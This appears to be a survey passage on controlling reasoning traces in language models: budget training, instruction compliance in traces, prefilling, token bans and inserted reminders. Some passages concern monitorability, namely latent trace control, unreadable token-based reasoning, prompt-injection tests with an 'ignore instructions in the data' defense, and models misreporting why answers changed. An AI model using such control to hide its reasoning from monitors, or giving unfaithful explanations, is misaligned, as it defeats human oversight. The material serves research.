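A model trained on short traces may be unable to use a larger budget later. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models with fixed output limits and then tested them with higher limits. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's percentage accuracy on 60 AIME problems before and after training with an 8,000-token limit.

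| Tokens allowed in the test | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| After training | 1.1 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

The trained model does far better than the original with a limit of 8,000 tokens and far worse with 64,000. Training with a 4,000-token limit had a similar effect, raising the average score by 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens and lowering it by 30.2 at 64,000. Even with 64,000 tokens available, that model's outputs averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. All 18 training runs on mathematics, across the three models, showed the same pattern of gains at short limits and losses at long ones.

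The cause seems to be how training treats unfinished work. An output that reaches the limit without an answer gets a reward of 0. On hard problems most long attempts end that way, so the updates make long reasoning less probable. Several variations support this explanation:

- Training on easy word problems, where fewer attempts reach the limit, produced a smaller gain at 8,000 tokens (11.6 points) and a smaller loss at 64,000 (6.8 points).
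- Adding a penalty for outputs close to the limit increased the loss at 64,000 tokens from 22.3 points to 28.8.
- Making the model answer when it reached the limit, and scoring that answer, largely removed the loss but also most of the gain.
- Supervised training on artificially shortened traces caused the same problem, while training on naturally short ones didn't.

Forcing the model to continue doesn't restore the lost accuracy. When Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the end marker and added "Wait" up to four times, the AIME score at 64,000 tokens stayed the same.

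These models were trained with one fixed limit rather than requests for different lengths, so their results don't transfer directly to L1. But L1's training also had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests only up to 3,600. L1's AIME 2024 score, 15 points below the original model's, fits the same pattern. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with longer outputs would close the gap. Until someone tests that, it's unclear whether asking such a model for 16,000 tokens will produce 16,000 tokens of useful reasoning.

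### Other tasks and larger models

L1 and BudgetThinker used small models and mostly mathematics problems. In newer work by Zavidnyi and colleagues, 8,000-token training lowered scores much less on other tasks than on mathematics. With 64,000 tokens allowed, the trained Qwen model scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 1.0 point below on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its average output fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on the science questions and from 38,320 to 8,310 on programming.

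Much of the improvement at low budgets may not need training. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen model failed to finish 96% of the science questions. Making it answer at the limit raised its accuracy by 56.2 points. The same step added only 8.9 points on AIME, where training added 34.8. Training to reason briefly therefore seems most useful on problems where the model can't answer well from incomplete reasoning.

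*StartLux-Decision* (2026) applied a length penalty to models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose between options. On decisions that require a lot of calculation, removing the penalty raised accuracy to 61.7% but made traces 40% longer than with a 3,072-token budget. About a third of the traces without the penalty failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, compared with a tenth under that budget. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy to 52.9%. The final models use the 3,072-token budget, which is fixed during training and not requested by users.

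The evidence that large models can be trained to keep to a requested token count is still weak. The largest attempt, INTELLECT-2, didn't succeed. The developers of Kimi K3 and Inkling used length penalties on far more capable models, but to train effort levels rather than adherence to a token count.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, train a model to replace its ordinary-language trace with a short run of tokens from a reserved vocabulary. These tokens have no meaning in any human language, so nobody can read the trace. A program allows only those tokens and closes the trace at a fixed maximum, so it always stays within the limit. The method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with comparable results on mathematics, instruction following and questions that combine several facts.

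## Instructions about the language, format and wording of the reasoning

The simplest way to shape a reasoning trace would be to specify the language or format in the prompt, but models rarely follow such instructions in their traces, though they often do in their answers. A user might want the model to reason in Spanish so that a Spanish speaker can follow the steps, or in a structured format that another program can read. Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose traces anyone can inspect, though OpenAI also reports figures for some of its closed models.

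### The same instruction for the trace and the answer

Kwon and colleagues built ReasonIF to measure this difference. It contains 300 questions, each paired with one instruction from one of six types. The questions come from five existing sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AMC and AIME (mathematics competitions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

| Type | Questions | Example |
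|---|---|---|
| Language | 52 | Reason only in Chinese |
| Word limit | 53 | Reason in fewer than 80 words |
| Disclaimer | 49 | End the reasoning with a fixed sentence saying that AI produced it |
| JSON | 47 | Wrap the reasoning in JSON |
| Capitals | 43 | Reason in English, in capital letters only |
| No commas | 56 | Use no commas in the reasoning |

Text-matching rules check compliance for five of the types, and a language-identification tool checks the sixth. Kwon and colleagues concede that few users would ask for capitals or a ban on commas, but they include these instructions to test control in general.

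Six open models answered every question under two conditions. The instruction applied either to the reasoning trace or to reasoning that the model had to set out in a marked part of its answer. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% in the trace. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 had the highest score in the answer, at 78.7%, but only 25.0% in the trace, where no other model scored higher.

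The question and the instruction are the same in both conditions, but in the trace the model has to solve the problem while following the instruction, whereas by the time it writes its answer it has usually solved the problem and only has to present the solution. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because even on GSM8K, where the problems are easy, the Qwen model's compliance was 69.8 percentage points lower in the trace than in the answer.

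Another possible explanation is that a model can't identify which part of its output counts as "reasoning". Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models with prompts that named the tags around the reasoning trace, but compliance barely changed.

### Languages, JSON and capital letters

The averages combine very different results. Each of the six models followed more than a quarter of the language instructions in its traces, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them. None of the models followed an instruction to reason in JSON or in capitals.

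The lowest language scores, at about 27%, are what a model would get by ignoring the instruction and always reasoning in English, since 14 of the 52 language instructions (26.9%) asked for English. DeepSeek-R1 scored perfectly, possibly because its training included a language reward.

DeepSeek-R1 had much less control over the other properties of its reasoning trace. No model followed more than a quarter (75) of the 300 instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all 52 about language, so it followed at most 23 of the other 248.

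A developer who needs reasoning steps in JSON should ask for them in the answer, where gpt-oss-120b complied three times out of four. The model writes this account after its reasoning, so the account may leave out or tidy up steps in the trace.

The word limits for each model depend on the length of its ordinary traces, so that it should meet them about 20% of the time even if it ignores them. A fixed limit would partly measure how long those traces usually are. For example, a limit of 200 words would not restrict a model that normally uses 150, but would severely restrict one that normally uses 3,000.

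Kwon and colleagues describe the limits inconsistently. In the main text, they say they calculated a separate limit for each model and question set. In the appendix, they say they used gpt-oss-120b's limits for all six models because its traces are usually the shortest. If the appendix is right, the 20% baseline holds only for gpt-oss-120b. A model with longer traces would score below 20% if it ignored the limit, and the scores would again depend partly on each model's usual trace length.

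### Compliance on harder questions

Models also seem to follow fewer instructions when the question is hard. For each of six models, Kwon and colleagues compared accuracy on the five question sets with compliance in the trace. The correlation was positive for every model, so compliance tended to be lower on the sets where the model made more mistakes. The correlation averaged 0.784 and ranged from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for gpt-oss-20b.

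Trace length could explain some of this, because harder questions tend to get longer traces, which have more places to break a rule. When Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.335 for the large Qwen model and to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1, but it hardly changed for three of the other models.

Each correlation uses only five points, one per question set. The instructions were assigned at random, and each set has only about ten of each type. A set that happened to get more language instructions would have a higher compliance score for that reason alone. All six models were also given the same pairs of questions and instructions, so any such imbalance would affect them all, and the similarity of their results is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be.

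### One sentence at the start of the trace

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, asked open models solving 198 GPQA questions to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." An output passed if the sentence appeared in the first 100 words of the trace. Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small passed more than half the time, both by a small margin.

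The other models failed in different ways. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of its outputs, but usually at the end of the trace. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it.

Most of these models had evidently processed the instruction, since the sentence appeared somewhere in the output. They may have put it in the wrong place because instructions in training data nearly always concern the answer, so models learn to apply them there. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

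The sentence has nothing to do with science questions, so the researchers also tried more relevant ones, such as a statement that the model would first check its understanding of the question, and saw the same failures. Compliance also varied by subject. Magistral-Small complied better on coding questions than on mathematics, while Qwen3-8B complied better on mathematics. A prompt that works for one kind of task therefore needs testing on others.

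Chen and colleagues wanted to use prompts to make small models reason more like a larger one. After this test, they edited the traces instead.

### Asking again and showing an example

Whenever a trace failed the check, Kwon and colleagues told the model it had ignored the instruction and asked again. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, but every model stayed below 45%.

Much of that gain may have little to do with the feedback. The procedure keeps every pass from the first round and gives only the failures another try, so compliance can't fall. If each attempt had an independent 15.6% chance of passing, two attempts would give

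1 − (1 − 0.156)² = 28.8%

which is already a gain of 13.2 points. The gain from chance alone is probably smaller than this, because some instructions never succeed however often the model tries. The improvement was also largest for word limits. Kwon and colleagues point out that on the second attempt the model has its earlier reasoning in front of it and often writes less, so it can meet the limit without trying to.

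Another option is to show the model what a compliant trace looks like. Van Deventer and colleagues tested this with eight instructions from ReasonIF and CoT-Control, a similar set of instructions about the trace. (The CoT-Control results in what follows come from later studies that used the set, not from the paper that introduced it.) The eight instructions are of three kinds:

- Leave something out: a given word, or first-person expressions.
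- Add something: a marker before each sentence, a marker after each sentence, or sentence numbers.
- Change the style: write in Spanish, in capitals, or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

GLM-5.2 scored 50.0% with only the instruction in the prompt, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Even allowing for partial credit, GLM-5.2's result shows that some reasoning models have considerable control over their traces. Adding an earlier exchange with a compliant trace raised GLM-5.2's score to 64.4%.

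Examples helped Qwen3-32B and OLMo less. They generally improved compliance with instructions to leave things out, but compliance with the three style instructions stayed close to zero. In most failures, with or without examples, the trace broke the rule at its first token.

### Training on edited traces

Since prompting has limited effects, Kwon and colleagues tried training gpt-oss-20b to follow instructions about its trace. They created the training data in three steps:

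1. Give the model prompts that include an instruction, and record its traces.
2. Edit each trace so that it complies. A program converted letters to capitals, deleted commas, added disclaimers and wrapped text in JSON, while OpenAI's GPT-4o translated or shortened traces.
3. Train the model to produce the edited trace when given the instruction.

The table shows the results in percent. The longer training run added another 715 examples.

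| Measure | Before | After 238 examples | After longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the trace | 11 | 27 | 44 |
| Accuracy | 77 | 73 | 68 |

After training on 238 examples, compliance rose from zero to 35% for capitals, 14% for disclaimers and 9% for JSON. Compliance with word limits fell, possibly because only 72% of the edited word-limit examples met their own limit. Longer training raised it to 38%.

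For most users, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit. Kwon and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and attribute the loss to overfitting on training questions that differ from the test questions. A broader set of training questions might reduce it.

Editing the finished trace may often be a better solution than training the model. The program that produced the training data made 99% to 100% of traces comply with the instructions on capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers. Anyone who can read the trace can run the same program on it without affecting the reasoning or the answer. Training is worth considering only if the model has to reason in the requested form, or if the trace must appear in that form as the model generates it.

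The training and the test used the same six types of instruction, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to follow other types of instruction about its trace. Nishimura-Gasparian examined this in *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (April 2026), a research note for METR, which evaluates AI models. The models were trained on ReasonIF's instruction types and tested on CoT-Control.

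After gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were each trained on 240 edited examples, their average compliance on 900 CoT-Control questions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The two gpt-oss models gained more than the Qwen3 models. Compliance improved most for instructions about upper and lower case, avoiding certain words and adding given sentences.

Nishimura-Gasparian takes the gain as evidence that the ability was already latent in the models, because 240 examples seem too few to teach a new skill. This is plausible for capitals and word avoidance, since the same models can often follow those instructions in an answer. Alternatively, the models may have learned something narrower, such as how to apply a formatting rule to a trace, since the two sets of instructions are similar. When Nishimura-Gasparian left out the capitals instruction, which appears in both sets, the average gain fell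 only from 5.9 to 5.0 points. This rules out direct overlap as the main cause, but not the broader similarity.

The note lists other limits. Developers are unlikely to train their models for this on purpose, so the set-up is somewhat unrealistic. The experiment didn't test long conversations or agents, and it didn't measure whether the trained models became harder to monitor. Training had a mixed effect on accuracy.

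In the published outputs, complying damaged the reasoning far more in some cases than in others. One instruction asked the model to put "meow" between words. The untrained gpt-oss-120b considered doing so but never started. The trained version did it, and the checking program counted this as a success even though the trace contained no coherent reasoning. Another instruction asked both versions of gpt-oss-20b to discuss the Heisenberg uncertainty principle without the word "uncertainty". Both complied by not naming the principle, which probably did very little harm to their reasoning.

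### Why higher effort can reduce compliance

Nishimura-Gasparian also varied the effort setting on the gpt-oss models. Compliance with both sets of instructions fell as effort rose, and this pattern generally held after training.

A simple calculation shows why longer traces are likely to fail more often. Suppose a model must avoid a certain word, and each sentence has an independent probability q of complying. The probability that a trace of n sentences passes is

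qⁿ

If each sentence independently follows the instruction with probability q = 0.99, a trace of 20 sentences passes 82% of the time and one of 200 sentences passes 13% of the time. Longer traces pass less often because a pass-or-fail check fails the whole trace for a single violation.

Some of the METR outputs fit this account. In one, gpt-oss-20b avoided the word "overlap" until the end of its trace and then used it. In another, it began by alternating upper and lower case as instructed but eventually returned to normal capitalization. The account doesn't fit cases where a model breaks the instruction at the first token. A model told to write in capitals has already failed if it opens with an ordinary "Okay", however long its reasoning runs.

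A lower effort level may therefore improve compliance with a rule that the model breaks only occasionally. The user would have to check that accuracy doesn't fall, as it probably would on hard problems.

### What OpenAI reports for its closed models

OpenAI tests the traces of its closed models itself and publishes results in its system cards, which are reports on a model's testing and safety. The cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 all have a section on control over the trace, which OpenAI measures with CoT-Control.

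In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares models at similar trace lengths because long traces are harder to control. The figures below are for traces of about 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol complies with these instructions about three times as often as GPT-5.5, but still only about once in 77 attempts. The increase appeared in all five sets of questions and for most types of instruction. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra complies about as often as earlier models. OpenAI says it is still investigating why Sol improved.

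Earlier OpenAI models scored much higher on a different measure. Nishimura-Gasparian gives 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The later figures cover only traces of about 5,000 tokens, and OpenAI left out one instruction type in the GPT-5.6 card for technical reasons, so the two groups of figures don't show that control collapsed after GPT-5.2. Within each group, the newest model has the highest score.

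A low score doesn't show whether a model is unable to follow an instruction or disregards it. The blogger thezvi raises this question in *GPT 5.5* and suggests that a model might have no reason to care what a user says about its private reasoning. OpenAI's observations give this some support. It reports that GPT-5.5 often reasoned at length about the instruction, including whether to obey it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often followed it directly or failed with little discussion.

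But a model can also fail after accepting an instruction. In one METR example, gpt-oss-120b had to solve a simple mathematics problem while reasoning in French. It wrote in its trace that it should reason in French but didn't do so, whereas the version trained on 240 examples followed the instruction. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and a compliance rate alone can't separate them. The distinction matters for safety monitoring because a model that could control its trace but normally doesn't might do so in other circumstances.

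### When reasoning weakens instructions about the answer

Reasoning can also make a model less likely to follow instructions about its answer. This is a different problem from failing to control the trace, and users of closed models can observe it directly.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) compared answers that models gave directly with answers they gave after a prompt to reason step by step. One of the tests was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%.

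Many of these were ordinary language models responding to a prompt, so the result is limited evidence about reasoning models. Li and colleagues also compared two pairs that are closer to the systems people use now. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its built-in reasoning turned on, 0.4 points lower than with it turned off. These losses are small, and the difference between the DeepSeek models could be due to differences in training.

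Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with structure and exact wording, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when they added helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed to contain no English.

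The researchers suggest that part of the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when choosing the next token. After reasoning, models gave less weight to the instruction's words while writing the answer.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in mathematics. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, each with a problem and one to three instructions about the response. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in only 50.71% of prompts.

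That score understates how often the model follows individual instructions, because a prompt with three instructions counts as a failure if the model breaks any of them. On average, Qwen3-14B followed 67% of the instructions in a prompt. If it followed each one independently with that probability, it would follow them all in 67% of prompts with one instruction, 45% with two and 30% with three. Those three figures average 47%, close to the actual score.

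Compliance was lower when the trace was longer. This correlation is weak evidence that length itself reduces compliance, because hard problems lead to long traces and may also distract the model from the instructions. Budget forcing is a better test because it keeps the problems the same. Fu and colleagues made a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue reasoning by adding "Wait" between two and eight times, and the share of instructions it followed on GSM8K fell steadily.

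Models trained to keep their outputs short also tended to follow instructions more often. The L1 models, which Aggarwal and Welleck trained from DeepScaleR to keep to short token budgets, followed every instruction in 19.8% of MathIF prompts, compared with 14.5% for DeepScaleR. Fu and colleagues also trained a model with output limits between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Compliance was highest with the shortest limit (19.1%) and lowest with the longest (14.3%), but it didn't fall with every increase in the limit, and differences of a few points could be due to chance in a test of this size.

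Training for reasoning can also reduce compliance. Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction in 16.0% of prompts before this training and in 7.6% to 10.5% afterwards, depending on the method, while its average mathematics score roughly doubled. In the other three models that Fu and colleagues trained, compliance changed by at most about two percentage points.

One remedy is to repeat the instruction just before the answer. Fu and colleagues did this by adding "Wait" and the instruction to the end of the reasoning trace. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Using a second call only to reformat the finished answer might avoid this loss.

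Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a separate classifier to decide, for each prompt, whether the model should reason first. This raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below its 75.2% without reasoning. Having the model review and revise its own answer worked better for some models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its 63.6% without reasoning, but required the model to generate a second round of text.

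## Writing part of the reasoning for the model

A model that ignores an instruction about its reasoning trace will often follow it if someone else writes the first few words of the trace. Anyone who can edit the trace during generation can therefore influence its language and style. They can also insert a reminder later in the trace or give the model new information while it is still working.

### How the first token decides the rest

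Van Deventer and colleagues attributed much of the non-compliance to the first token of the trace. Qwen3-32B opens almost every trace with "Okay", whatever the prompt asks for. Instructions to use capitals, Spanish or leetspeak, or to omit a word, lowered the probability of "Okay" only from 99.89% to 99.40%, and "Alright" accounted for another 0.44%. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the probability of "Okay" fell from 99.52% to 98.48%.

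Opening with an ordinary "Okay" breaks three of those four instructions. "OKAY" is a different token (or several), so a trace in capitals has to begin with something the model almost never generates. An ordinary opening then makes more ordinary text likely, which Van Deventer and colleagues offer as a possible reason why models don't switch to the requested style later.

The instruction does have some effect on the model. The researchers took traces in which Qwen and OLMo had failed to follow one of four instructions: write in capitals, write in leetspeak, number each sentence, or put a marker before each sentence. Between 97.9% and 98.9% of these traces broke the rule with their first token. The researchers then recalculated the first-token probabilities with and without the instruction. In every combination of model and instruction, the instruction made compliant tokens more probable, but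 their combined probability stayed below 0.25%.

This is consistent with METR's fine-tuning tests, which suggest that models already have some latent control over their traces. It also means that a model can score near zero even when it does respond to the instruction.

Not every model has such a fixed opening. GLM-5.2 began with "The question" in 77.7% of its traces without an instruction and 30.0% with one. Some open models depart from their usual style when given only the instruction. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 out of 1 for reasoning in Spanish, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82 for reasoning in capital letters.

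### Examples, supplied openings and banned words

Van Deventer and colleagues tried three ways to get past the opening.

- **Worked examples.** The prompt includes another question with up to five sentences of compliant reasoning and its answer.
- **Prefilling.** A program writes the first 1 to 64 tokens of the trace, and the model continues. The researchers took these tokens from a compliant trace for the same question and left them out of the score.
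- **Banning the usual opening.** The program sets the probability of "Okay" and "Alright" to zero for the first token only. The model picks from what remains and then continues as normal.

A ban can work because it magnifies small differences in probability among the remaining tokens. Under the four instructions above, "Okay" and "Alright" together take 99.84% of Qwen's probability, leaving 0.16% for everything else. Suppose a compliant token has 0.04%. Once the program removes both openings and rescales the rest, that token's probability rises to 0.04 / 0.16, or 25%.

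The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores for the eight instructions. The last two columns come from a separate run, in which the average without prefilling was 0.06. The averages for examples and prefilling are calculated from the individual scores.

| Instruction | Instruction only | Example | Ban | Ban and example | 1 token supplied | 64 tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before each sentence | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
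| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Marker after each sentence | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Leetspeak | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Omit a word | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| No first person | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
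| **Average** | 0.078 | 0.26 | 0.254 | 0.490 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

OLMo's average rose from 0.029 to about 0.06 with an example, 0.225 with the ban, and 0.374 with both. For both models, the combination raised the score by more than the sum of the separate gains. In capitals, for instance, Qwen scored 0.03 with an example, 0.10 with a ban, and 0.78 with both. The example seems to show the model what to write, while the ban stops it from starting in the usual way.

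Combining the example with the ban doesn't always help. Qwen put a marker after each sentence more often with the example alone, and OLMo reasoned in Spanish more often with the ban alone (0.78, against 0.44 with both). Under a ban, the model may also still use another conventional opening. That is probably why the ban had no effect on numbered sentences in Qwen, where supplying a single token raised the score to 0.79.

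Prefilling was less useful for GLM-5.2, which could already follow many of the instructions. Supplying 64 tokens raised its average score only from 0.63 to 0.70, and supplying one token lowered it to 0.52. With one token, its score for numbered sentences fell from 0.77 to 0.05. A difficult opening can't explain these drops, so prefilling needs to be tested on each model.

Van Deventer and colleagues scored the trace's compliance whether or not the answer was correct, so the gains don't show that the reasoning was still useful. The questions were also mostly easy, with 224 of the 240 question-instruction pairs coming from two sets of commonsense and school-science questions. Compliance tends to be lower on hard questions and in long traces.

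### Why leaving something out responds less

Prefilling the start of Qwen's reasoning had little effect on whether it left out a given word. Its score was 0.25 without prefilling, 0.23 with one prefilled token and 0.32 with 64. OLMo's score never exceeded 0.07.

A trace that must avoid the word "overlap" can begin with "Okay" and still comply, so there is no wrong first token to correct. A longer opening doesn't help much either, because 64 tokens without "overlap" look like any other text. When the instruction is to reason in Spanish, 64 tokens of Spanish show the requested pattern in nearly every word, and the model can continue it.

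The scoring widens the difference. A 100-sentence trace scores 0.99 if it is missing one marker, but 0 if it contains a forbidden word once. Instructions to leave something out would therefore look harder even if the model made mistakes equally often with both kinds of instruction.

Whether an instruction affects the first token may matter more than whether it asks the model to add something or leave it out. One instruction asks for a marker after each sentence and two others ask the model to leave something out, but all three allow the usual "Okay" at the start. Supplying one token didn't improve Qwen's score for the marker instruction and barely changed its scores for the other two. A worked example raised the marker score from 0.06 to 0.69 and also raised the other two scores.

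Avoiding the first person is a partial exception to this pattern, since banning "Okay" raised Qwen's score from 0.14 to 0.47. Perhaps a different opening leads to more impersonal text because "Okay" usually introduces a conversational style full of "I" and "me".

Across twelve models with no intervention, scores on the six instructions to add something or change the style had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another and −0.29 with scores on the two instructions to leave something out. This supports the idea that leaving something out is a separate ability. Qwen3.6-27B, which reasoned almost entirely in Spanish when asked, scored 0.00 when told to leave out a word. Twelve models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

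### What customers of closed models can do

Customers can put worked examples in any prompt, but if the provider hides the trace, they cannot check how the examples affected the reasoning. Better prompts may not help much anyway. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper that introduced CoT-Control, reports that even automatically optimised prompts did not meaningfully raise compliance.

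Prefilling the trace works only if the interface accepts it. Anthropic used to let customers write the start of Claude's answer, but not in requests with extended thinking, according to its 2025 documentation. Anthropic also ties the reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1 to the conversation before it, and one setting makes the API drop the reasoning if that conversation has changed.

A ban requires control over how the program picks each token, which even the API for GLM-5.2 did not allow. Discarding traces with the wrong opening instead would be impractical. With Qwen's probabilities, only 0.16% of traces would be kept, so each usable one would take about 600 attempts.

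Some researchers imitate prefilling on closed models by turning off the built-in reasoning and starting a reasoning section in the visible answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) used a similar substitute with GPT-5.4-Mini but warned that it doesn't faithfully reproduce an intervention in the model's own reasoning. The visible version may be good enough for a customer who only needs the model to show its steps in a certain format.

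One argument for keeping these interfaces closed is safety. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) warns that public access to the reasoning trace could help malicious users bypass a model's safeguards, although its experiments use inserted text to make models safer.

### Inserting a reminder into the trace

Inserted text can also improve the answer without changing the style of the trace. In *Thinking Intervention*, a program checks the latest tokens for a trigger, such as the word "wait" or the marker that opens or closes the trace. When the trigger appears, the program adds a sentence and the model continues from there.

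Suppose a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas. The program begins the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The user's instruction applies to the answer, and the test checks for commas there, not in the trace.

On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, this raised the share of answers that followed every instruction by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four open models. Much of the benefit came simply from repeating the instruction. R1-Qwen-32B improved by 6.7 points over the unchanged prompt, but by only 1.9 over a prompt that included the same reminder.

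A second test hid an unrelated instruction in the material the model had to work on. The inserted sentence told the model to follow instructions in the task and ignore any in the data. The table shows how often each model ignored the hidden instruction, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Sentence in the trace | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
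| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 43.4 |

A sentence in the trace worked better than a reminder in the prompt for two models, equally well for one and worse for QwQ-32B. Using both worked best for all four and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by at most 1.2 points out of 100. Even so, most of these models followed the hidden instruction more often than a developer could accept.

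The largest gains came in a test of harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of them by default. When the trace began with a sentence describing the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, refusals rose by more than 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests. A longer safety text raised refusals further but also made the model refuse more requests it should have answered.

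Text at the start of the trace worked better than the same text in the middle or near the end. The paper attributes this to a model becoming harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while in the wrong direction. Writing the sentence as "you should" rather than "I should" made little difference. A second model that monitored and rewrote the trace sometimes did better than a fixed sentence, but used more computation.

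*Thinking Intervention* also suggests why a sentence in the trace can work where a prompt fails. Its attention maps show that the model attends more to its own earlier reasoning than to the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the maps don't prove that attention causes the improvement. The paper also tested early reasoning models, and newer ones may already follow a reminder in the prompt more reliably.

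### How strongly inserted text affects the answer

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserted text can override an answer that a model would almost always give. They asked three open models 50 questions that each called for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that nearly always appeared in the list, which was Einstein for the question about scientists.

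They then inserted an order to leave the item out. One version gave an extreme reason (the model hates humans), and the other gave a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). The table shows the percentage of answers that still included the expected item.

| Model | No inserted text | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
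| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the trace causally affects the answer. The evidence is strong for inserted text, since nothing else changed. But the text was a direct order, so the experiment provides less evidence about how an ordinary step that the model wrote itself influences the answer. DeepSeek-R1 also followed the extreme reason more often than the plausible one, which suggests that the models weren't judging the reasons on their merits. The extreme version was more emphatic and ended by repeating the order.

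In a case study, the model attributed an order to the user when it appeared in the prompt, but wrote in the first person, "I should avoid Lincoln", when the same order appeared in its trace. Hao and colleagues didn't report how often an order in each position changed the answer, so this doesn't establish that orders are more effective in the trace than in the prompt.

When asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave a reason other than the inserted one. With the extreme text, they mentioned the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. The model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the inserted text worked. Comparing answers with and without the text is a better check.

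Inserted text sometimes fails because the model returns to its original position. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where a model had a stable preference, such as independent games over blockbusters. The model was given reasoning for the other option that broke off mid-sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference, or at least moved away from the supplied one, in 48.6% of cases. As with other closed models in the study, the supplied reasoning was placed in its visible answer, so the figure may not apply to its hidden reasoning.

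When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified about a third of the supplied passages as not its own and never flagged text it had written. It often reverted without identifying the passage, and sometimes identified the passage but followed it anyway. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models identified the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they reverted. Matching the model's style may therefore make inserted text harder to notice without making the model more likely to follow it.

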